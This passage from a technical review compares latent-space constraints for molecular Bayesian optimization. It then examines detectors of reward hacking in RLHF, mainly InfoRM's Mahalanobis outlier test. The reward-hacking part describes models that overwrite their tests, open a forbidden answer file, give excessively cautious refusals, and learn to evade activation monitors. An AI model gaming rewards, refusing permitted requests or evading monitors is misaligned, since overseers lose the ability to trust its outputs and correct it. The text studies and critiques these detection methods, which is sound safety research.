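The largest benchmark has 25 tasks with 300 evaluations each. COWBOYS had the highest average score on 19 tasks, and on one task every method scored zero. Several of its leads were much smaller than the spread between its five runs. Its clearest loss was on plain logP, where it reached 10.7 and a method that searches along random lines reached 19.5. Ronen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that links logP values above 5 to poor absorption in the body, so a higher score on this task probably doesn't mean a better drug.

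COWBOYS changes both the search and the surrogate. To separate their effects, Moss and colleagues also ran its sampler with a surrogate in the latent space. This version beat TuRBO, which searches a box around the best point so far, on 13 tasks and lost on 7. With the same sampler settings, moving the surrogate from latent vectors to fingerprints improved the average on 20 tasks and lowered it on 3. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the fingerprint surrogate rather than from searching without a box.

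#### Later methods

*Acquisition Function-Guided Generation for Bayesian Optimization over Discrete Spaces* (Ancilli, Wedenig et al., 2026) extends the idea to other generators and acquisition functions. The method multiplies the generator's distribution by an acquisition function ℓ, which is the same as tilting it towards the reward log ℓ. If ℓ is expected improvement, which has no fixed upper limit, the cap of 1/Z no longer applies. With a normalizing flow as the generator, the method beat the previous best methods on most of the paper's molecular benchmarks.

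Kopf, Nevado and Schwaller (2026), in *Sample Efficient Generative Optimization for Molecular Design*, also steered a generator with a surrogate. They matched or exceeded the best results on a standard benchmark with a tenth of the evaluations other methods used.

### The same surrogate on a shell and in a box

Průšek and colleagues tested the shell more directly by comparing it with a box, using the same type of Gaussian process in both. They ran 11 molecular tasks with 40 random seeds and 30 evaluations per run. The shell's radius was the average norm of the five starting molecules, and the box covered the 1st to 99th percentile of each coordinate.

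The shell did better on 9 of the 11 tasks when the program chose the best of 2,048 random candidates at each step, but it had no advantage when a gradient-based optimizer maximized the acquisition function instead.

One likely reason is the difference in optimization pressure. Choosing the best of 2,048 candidates takes only 6.6 nats, so the chosen vector still resembles a random point from its region. A gradient search can find extreme directions even when the norm is fixed. The study didn't test this explanation.

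The result also depends on the size of the box. If the coordinates are roughly normal, random points in this box have norms about 1.34 times those of the codes, or around 10.7, which is above the codes' 95th percentile of 9.14. A smaller box would have put its random candidates at the right distance from the origin, so the experiment may show the benefit of searching at the right radius more than the benefit of searching a spherical region. The program also rescaled the coordinates for the surrogate in the box but not on the shell.

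A search without a surrogate tried 16 random points on the shell, then took 9 steps of decreasing size from the best point so far. After 30 evaluations, Průšek and colleagues detected no difference between this search and the Gaussian process on the shell, although the Gaussian process was ahead earlier.

### Scores computed from the decoder

A different kind of constraint uses the decoder to estimate where its output is reliable. Notin and colleagues measure how much plausible versions of the decoder disagree, by running it many times with random parts switched off. Their score is

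(entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the predictions).

The score is zero if all versions predict the same distribution over molecules, even if that distribution is broad. The search rejects latent vectors whose score exceeds a threshold, typically the 99th percentile of scores on the training data.

They compared this with a cutoff on prior density. With an N(0, I) prior, such a cutoff rejects only long vectors. The first four rows below use a 56-dimensional SMILES model, and the last uses the decoder that produces only valid molecules. Each cell lists results for no constraint, then the density cutoff, then the decoder score.

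| Search | Share of valid molecules | Best penalized logP |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, box bound 5 | 22%, 30%, 33% | 4.0, 4.2, 4.5 |
| Bayesian, box bound 10 | 1%, 3%, 11% | 3.9, 2.9, 6.6 |
| Bayesian, box bound 15 | 1%, 1%, 5% | 10.3, 3.9, 27.6 |
| Gradient ascent, SMILES model | 4%, 57%, 22% | 5.1, 4.8, 5.8 |
| Gradient ascent, always-valid decoder | 1%, 82%, 89% (top ten passing quality filters) | 1.2, 3.0, 7.7 (passing filters) |

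The low validity in the boxes is unsurprising. If a bound of 5 means that each coordinate lies between −5 and 5, random points in the smallest box have norms near 22, about three times the prior's shell radius of 7.5.

#### The Latent Exploration Score

Ronen and colleagues use the decoder's derivatives instead. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the decoder's output probabilities with respect to z. Leaving aside a small technical extension of the output, the Latent Exploration Score (LES) is

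S(z) = −½·log det(JᵀJ).

The score S(z) is the volume term in the log density of the decoder's output when z follows the prior. Ronen and colleagues drop the prior's term because it is much smaller, so the norm of z doesn't enter the score directly. S(z) is high where the output barely changes with z, for example where the decoder is confident about every character. The search maximizes the acquisition function plus λ·S(z), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

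The score was tested on 22 VAEs for molecules and arithmetic expressions. The table gives the score's AUROC for telling valid from invalid latent points, then the results of 30 optimization experiments with 500 evaluations each. Molecules in SELFIES count as valid if they pass quality filters. The last column gives the best logP, averaged over nine SMILES models.

| Method | AUROC | Share of valid outputs | Average rank of best value, out of 7 | Best logP |
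|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | – | 26% | 6.17 | 2.1 |
| TuRBO | – | 38% | 5.70 | 2.4 |
| Ten gradient steps, no constraint | – | 55% | 3.15 | 3.3 |
| The same, prior-density penalty | 0.29 | 53% | 3.86 | 3.3 |
| The same, decoder-uncertainty limit | 0.88 | 64% | 4.17 | 2.9 |
| The same, probability of the likeliest output | 0.91 | 59% | 2.76 | 3.4 |
| The same, LES | 0.93 | 62% | 2.15 | 3.4 |

LES gave the best property values overall, but output probability, a much simpler measure, came close. The uncertainty limit produced slightly more valid outputs and lower property values, which differs from what Notin and colleagues found.

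The largest improvement came from replacing the box search with ten gradient steps, before adding any penalty. In the SMILES models, the stated step sizes allow a total movement of at most about 0.05, which effectively put a strict limit on the search's distance from its starting point. This limit may explain more of the valid outputs than any of the scores do.

A related score that uses the decoder's outputs before they are converted to probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.78. Le Lan and Dinh point out that density depends on the choice of coordinates, and here one choice works much better than another.

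### Typical codes and valid molecules

The arithmetic experiments of Notin and colleagues show most clearly that a latent vector can be typical under the prior and still decode to an invalid output. A Bayesian search for a formula that fits a target curve produced valid expressions 77% of the time without a constraint, 76% with a cutoff that rejected vectors of unusually low prior density, and 98% with the decoder score. Vectors far from the prior can also decode to valid outputs. Among SMILES codes drawn from there, those with low decoder uncertainty produced valid molecules much more often than the rest.

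The norm still matters when a search moves away from the origin. Gradient ascent on the SMILES model produced 57% valid molecules with the density cutoff and 22% with the decoder score. But the best property value was lower with the cutoff, so the cutoff seems to have kept the search among ordinary molecules.

The AUROC of 0.29 for prior density is weak evidence against norm tests, because the calculation may have reversed the sign of the score. Taken literally, 0.29 means that valid points tend to have lower prior density than invalid ones. On three SELFIES models the figure was between 0.02 and 0.06, an almost perfect ranking in reverse. But a third of the test points came from a Gaussian five times as wide as the prior, and Notin and colleagues found high decoder uncertainty and few valid molecules that far out. If the sign was reversed, the average would be 0.71.

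None of these studies measured how well a two-sided norm test predicts validity. The density cutoff and the density penalty both favour points near the origin, and Průšek and colleagues compared property scores, not the proportion of molecules that were valid. The studies also did not compare constraints at equal gains in the acquisition function, so a constraint may look safer partly because it allows less optimization.

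## Detecting reward hacking in the latent space of a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They then train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and train the language model further using the reward model's score as the proxy reward. This training changes the language model instead of searching for a latent vector, but the reward model still computes a latent vector for each answer. If answers that exploit the reward model have unusual latent vectors, a distance test might detect them.

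Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model for this purpose, called InfoRM.

### Compressing an answer to a short code

An ordinary reward model computes its score from thousands of activations. InfoRM first compresses them into a code s of 128 or 256 numbers. It follows the information bottleneck principle, which is to keep whatever predicts the preference and discard the rest. The objective is to maximize

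I(s; y) − β·I(x; s | y),

where I is mutual information, x is the pair of answers with their prompt, y records which answer people preferred, and β is the price of each nat of other information.

Both terms are hard to compute, so training uses a bound. For each answer, an encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for every coordinate, and the code is a random draw from that Gaussian. A small network g turns the code into a reward. For each pair of answers, training maximizes

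log ℓ( g(s_chosen) − g(s_rejected) ) − β·(K_chosen + K_rejected).

The logistic function ℓ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) gives the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen answer. K is the KL divergence of an answer's code from N(0, I), the same penalty as in a variational autoencoder:

K = ½ · Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²).

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the KL penalty and carries no information about the answer, while one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 2.3 nats.

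The latent space has 128 coordinates, but the bottleneck should limit the encoder to an average of at most 3.5 nats per answer when β = 0.1, the value that worked best in the experiments. An encoder that ignores the answers and guesses scores log ½, or −0.69, with no penalty. A trained model should score at least as well, and its first term can't exceed zero, so β times the sum of the two penalties should average at most 0.69. Dividing by β and then by two, for the two answers, gives the limit of 3.5 nats. This assumes that the program sums K over the coordinates, as the formula does.

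### The distance, the metric and the penalty

The detection procedure has four steps:

1. Encode answers from the SFT model, the language model before reinforcement learning, and estimate the mean m and covariance Σ of their codes.
2. Encode an answer from the model after reinforcement learning, and compute its squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m).
3. If the SFT codes are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the code has dimensions. Flag the answer if a value this large has a probability below 1%.
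4. Report the share of flagged answers, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

In 128 dimensions, ordinary answers should have distances near 11.3, and the threshold is about 13.0. MOP should therefore be about 1% before reinforcement learning.

The same distance can also serve as a penalty. Training then maximizes r(x) − γ·D(x), where r is InfoRM's reward and γ is typically 0.1.

### Results on four language models

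Miao and colleagues tested the method on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference datasets and examined the codes on 15 datasets. GPT-4 judged an answer to be hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question.

Hacked answers had clearly larger distances for every model and dataset. The distances for answers that GPT-4 labeled normal overlapped with those for the SFT model's answers, even though the normal answers also came from the model after reinforcement learning. The paper shows the distances as histograms, without averages or detection rates, so the separation is hard to compare with that of other detectors.

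When the proxy was an ordinary reward model, MOP (still computed from InfoRM's codes) stayed low at first and rose sharply later in training. On two datasets with Llama2-7B, stopping training when MOP rose gave better answers than training with a KL penalty. This is good evidence that MOP can be useful, because nothing in that training rewarded a low distance.

The table compares answers from models trained with the distance penalty to answers from models trained with InfoRM alone or with InfoRM and a KL penalty. Each cell gives the distance penalty's wins and losses as judged by GPT-4. The remaining comparisons were ties.

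| Language model | Against no penalty, helpfulness prompts | Against no penalty, harmlessness prompts | Against KL penalty, helpfulness prompts | Against KL penalty, harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28%, 24% | 39%, 16% | 57%, 13% | 30%, 24% |
| Llama3-8B | 26%, 21% | 44%, 18% | 62%, 17% | 32%, 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 32%, 19% | 42%, 20% | 51%, 16% | 33%, 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32%, 28% | 35%, 20% | 51%, 17% | 32%, 28% |

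InfoRM alone produced little hacking on helpfulness prompts, and the distance penalty added little there. The penalty helped much more on harmlessness prompts, where some hacking remained, but the KL penalty did nearly as well. The distance penalty's main advantage seems to be that it doesn't make helpful answers worse. The bottleneck itself made a larger difference. With Llama2-7B, InfoRM without any penalty beat an ordinary reward model by 59% to 14% on helpfulness prompts and 64% to 8% on harmlessness.

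### The Gaussian assumption

Miao and colleagues try to make the codes approximately Gaussian instead of testing whether they are. They keep only the codes inside a high-probability ellipsoid, which removes outliers but doesn't make the remaining codes Gaussian. Trimming also shrinks the estimated covariance, so more than 1% of untrimmed SFT answers would exceed the threshold even if the codes were Gaussian.

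They also remap the codes before the test, preserving local structure, and note that this makes hacked answers easier to distinguish. Part of the separation in MOP may therefore come from the remapping.

Estimating the covariance also adds false alarms. If it is estimated from 1,000 SFT answers and the codes are perfectly Gaussian in 128 dimensions, about 14% of new SFT answers would exceed the nominal 1% threshold. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of distances among SFT answers held out from the estimate fixes all of these problems and needs no Gaussian assumption.

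The penalty K may make the codes Gaussian, depending on whether the program adds the random noise when it measures distances. The paper's notation doesn't show whether it does. If K averages at most 3.5 nats per answer on the preference data, the overall distribution of noisy codes is within 3.5 nats of N(0, I). Mahalanobis distance would then be almost the same as Euclidean distance from the mean. In the experiments, however, Mahalanobis distance separated hacked answers from the others, while the two groups' Euclidean distances overlapped heavily.

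This suggests that the distances come from the encoder's means or from the remapped codes. The bound on K limits the average squared norm of the means to at most 7, compared with 128 for draws from N(0, I). Most directions then have very little variance, and Mahalanobis distance magnifies deviations along them. Hacked answers would stand out because they move in directions where ordinary answers barely vary. K doesn't require the means to have a Gaussian distribution.

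### Hacking or a change of style

Normal answers overlap with SFT answers, so the distance doesn't mark everything that reinforcement learning changes. But GPT-4's three criteria mostly concern visible features of the text, and the published examples are long, repetitive or moralizing. The distance may therefore respond to length or to the tone of a refusal. A useful control would ask the SFT model for good answers in an unusual style, such as verse, and check whether their distances rise too.

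In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) included a style control in a different setting. They trained small language models on programming problems and let the models overwrite the function that tests their solutions, so that hacking was easy to identify. To detect it, they wrote 60 pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differ in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut. The difference in activations between the sentences in a pair, averaged over all pairs, gives a "shortcut" direction.

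Projection onto this direction separated hacked answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57, so these hacks weren't just a change in one of those styles. This comparison is less informative about InfoRM, because GPT-4 counted verbosity as one kind of hacking in that work.

Another detector may respond partly to which model wrote an answer, rather than to reward hacking. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one copy of a language model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They then trained linear classifiers to distinguish the two copies using sparse features of their activations. On copies trained on mixtures of the two datasets, the classifiers agreed with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers with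 F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95. The training labels recorded only which copy produced the activations, so the classifiers could also have used any difference in style between the datasets.

### Outliers in ordinary reward models

Miao and colleagues report that outliers in an ordinary reward model don't reliably correspond to hacking, and conclude that a reliable correspondence is unique to InfoRM. Their evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances. Comparing Mahalanobis distances in the two models' latent spaces would be more convincing.

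An earlier study found a similar signal without a bottleneck. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, took the last-layer vector e of an ordinary reward model and computed

√(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + the sum of e·eᵀ over all answers in the preference data.

The constant λ keeps M invertible. The resulting measure is close to a Mahalanobis distance, except that it is taken from the origin and uses the preference data instead of SFT answers.

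The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter language model trained against a proxy reward model of the same size, with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model supplying the true value. The distance rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. On a summarization task, it tracked the gap better than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did. This shows that an ordinary reward model's latent space can reveal growing overoptimization, which weakens the claim that InfoRM is unique. It doesn't show that the distance can identify individual hacked answers, because the distance and the gap both tend to grow during training.

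### The case for the penalty as pessimism

Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for penalizing distance. Suppose the true reward is θ·s for some unknown vector θ, and the preference data confine θ to an ellipsoid of radius R around the estimate θ̂, with its shape set by Σ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest reward that an answer could then have is

θ̂·s − R·√(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s).

Replacing s with s − m in the square root gives the distance penalty. They call the penalty equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average reward under the worst θ in the ellipsoid.

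The equivalence doesn't hold in general, even for a linear reward. The proof moves the choice of θ inside the average, so each answer gets its own worst θ. But a single reward function has to apply to all answers, and a θ that is worst for one may be good for another. The proof also treats the two answers in a preference pair as independent draws from the SFT model. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they are unlikely to be independent, and the Anthropic datasets contain answers from other models.

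Zhang and colleagues derive a penalty that uses one worst case for all answers. It is proportional to √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g), where g is the difference between the average latent vectors of the model's answers and a set of reference answers. They prove that this penalty is less conservative than penalizing each answer separately. In evaluations that combined GPT-4 with human labelling, it beat the per-answer version 36% to 25% on dialogue and 67% to 30% on summarization.

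The InfoRM penalty also has a weakness that follows from its shape. Suppose the reward rises by b for each standard deviation that a code moves in some direction, while its other components stay the same. The penalty rises by less than γ per standard deviation, however far the code moves. If b is at least γ, the penalty never stops the search. If b is smaller, a code that starts at a typical distance from the mean stops after moving

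√d · b / √(γ² − b²)

standard deviations. In 128 dimensions, with b equal to half of γ, this is 6.5 standard deviations, which brings the answer almost exactly to the MOP threshold. The real decoder isn't linear, so its reward may level off earlier.

The penalty is smallest at the mean of the SFT codes, so it pulls answers towards an atypical point. MOP flags only large distances and would miss answers that end up near the mean. Penalizing the difference between D and its usual value would avoid this pull towards the mean.

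### Detection after training against the detector

MOP is no longer independent evidence of hacking once training penalizes the distance it is based on. Miao and colleagues cite low MOP under the penalty as further confirmation that hacking has decreased, but the penalty would lower MOP even if hacking continued in another form. GPT-4's judgments are better evidence because the penalty doesn't act on them directly.

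*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) measures how well activation-based detectors hold up during RL. It reports that models can learn to evade a monitor, and that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts its usefulness during training.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic puzzles whose answers were in a forbidden file. With ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When they subtracted an activation-based score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96–98% of the puzzles without it. The puzzles made this easier than usual, because the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt.

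Before training, a linear probe recognized forbidden file access with a balanced accuracy of 98%. After 150 updates, its accuracy was 87–90% when the probe's score affected only the reward, and 57% when training also directly adjusted the activations used to compute it. In every case, a new probe trained on fresh labels reached 97–98%. The activations still contained the information, so a tester who can obtain new labels should refit the probe during training.

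InfoRM's penalty only affects the reward, and a separate reward model with fixed weights computes the code. Reinforcement learning can therefore change which answers the language model writes, but not the distance InfoRM assigns to a given answer. A fixed measurement does not necessarily keep the answers good, though. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score answers for harmfulness. Harmfulness on a standard test, measured by a separate scorer, fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, but with longer training the answers became moralizing passages or repeated refusals. The frozen model still gave these answers low harmfulness scores, although they have some of the faults that GPT-4 labeled as hacking in the InfoRM experiments.

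Wu and Tang also used their shortcut direction as a training penalty. The share of hacked answers fell from 99.9% to 24.9% for one model and from 78.9% to 15.1% for another. With a penalty based on another language model's judgment of each answer, the shares were 31.6% and 23.6%. The published method reads the activations at the end of the prompt, which would give every answer to that prompt the same score, so the code presumably read them from the answers. The direction hardly changed when models trained without the penalty (the cosine stayed at 0.99 or above), but this doesn't establish whether the direction still identifies the hacks that remain after training with the penalty.

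Some detectors run only after training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering (2026)* applies linear probes during long programming tasks and changes the model's activations only when they move far enough in the hacking direction. This avoids training the model against the probe, although a developer who keeps only the models that pass the probe would still be applying selection pressure against it.

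### When a bottleneck makes hacking easier to see

A Gaussian can shift by up to √(2d) nats in an unknown direction before its squared distance rises by two standard deviations. This limit is 16 nats in InfoRM's 128 dimensions and 91 nats in Llama2-7B's 4,096 activations. A shift that reaches the limit in InfoRM's space would raise the squared distance by only 0.35 standard deviations in Llama2-7B's.

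Compression can't create evidence, by the data-processing inequality, so it helps detection only by removing more noise than signal. To be detectable, the squared shift, measured in units of the noise variance, must reach 181 in 4,096 dimensions but only 32 in 128. The bottleneck therefore makes the shift easier to detect if it keeps more than about 18% of the squared shift. A random projection to 128 dimensions keeps only 3% on average, so it would make detection harder. A bottleneck trained on preferences can keep much more if hacking moves the code in directions that help predict preferences.

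A more sensitive test can raise an alarm too early. Reinforcement learning is supposed to move answers towards higher rewards, and a test that pools answers would detect this shift while the answers were still improving. If 100 answers share the same shift, pooling them lowers the detection limit in 128 dimensions to 0.16 nats per answer. MOP's relatively high threshold for individual answers may be part of why it stays low until hacking begins.

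InfoRM also computes the reward from the code alone, so two answers with the same code have the same reward and the same distance, however else they differ. Suppose people in the preference data favour confident answers, and the encoder records confidence but not whether the claims are true. A confident false answer then has the same code as a confident true one, and neither MOP nor the penalty can distinguish them.
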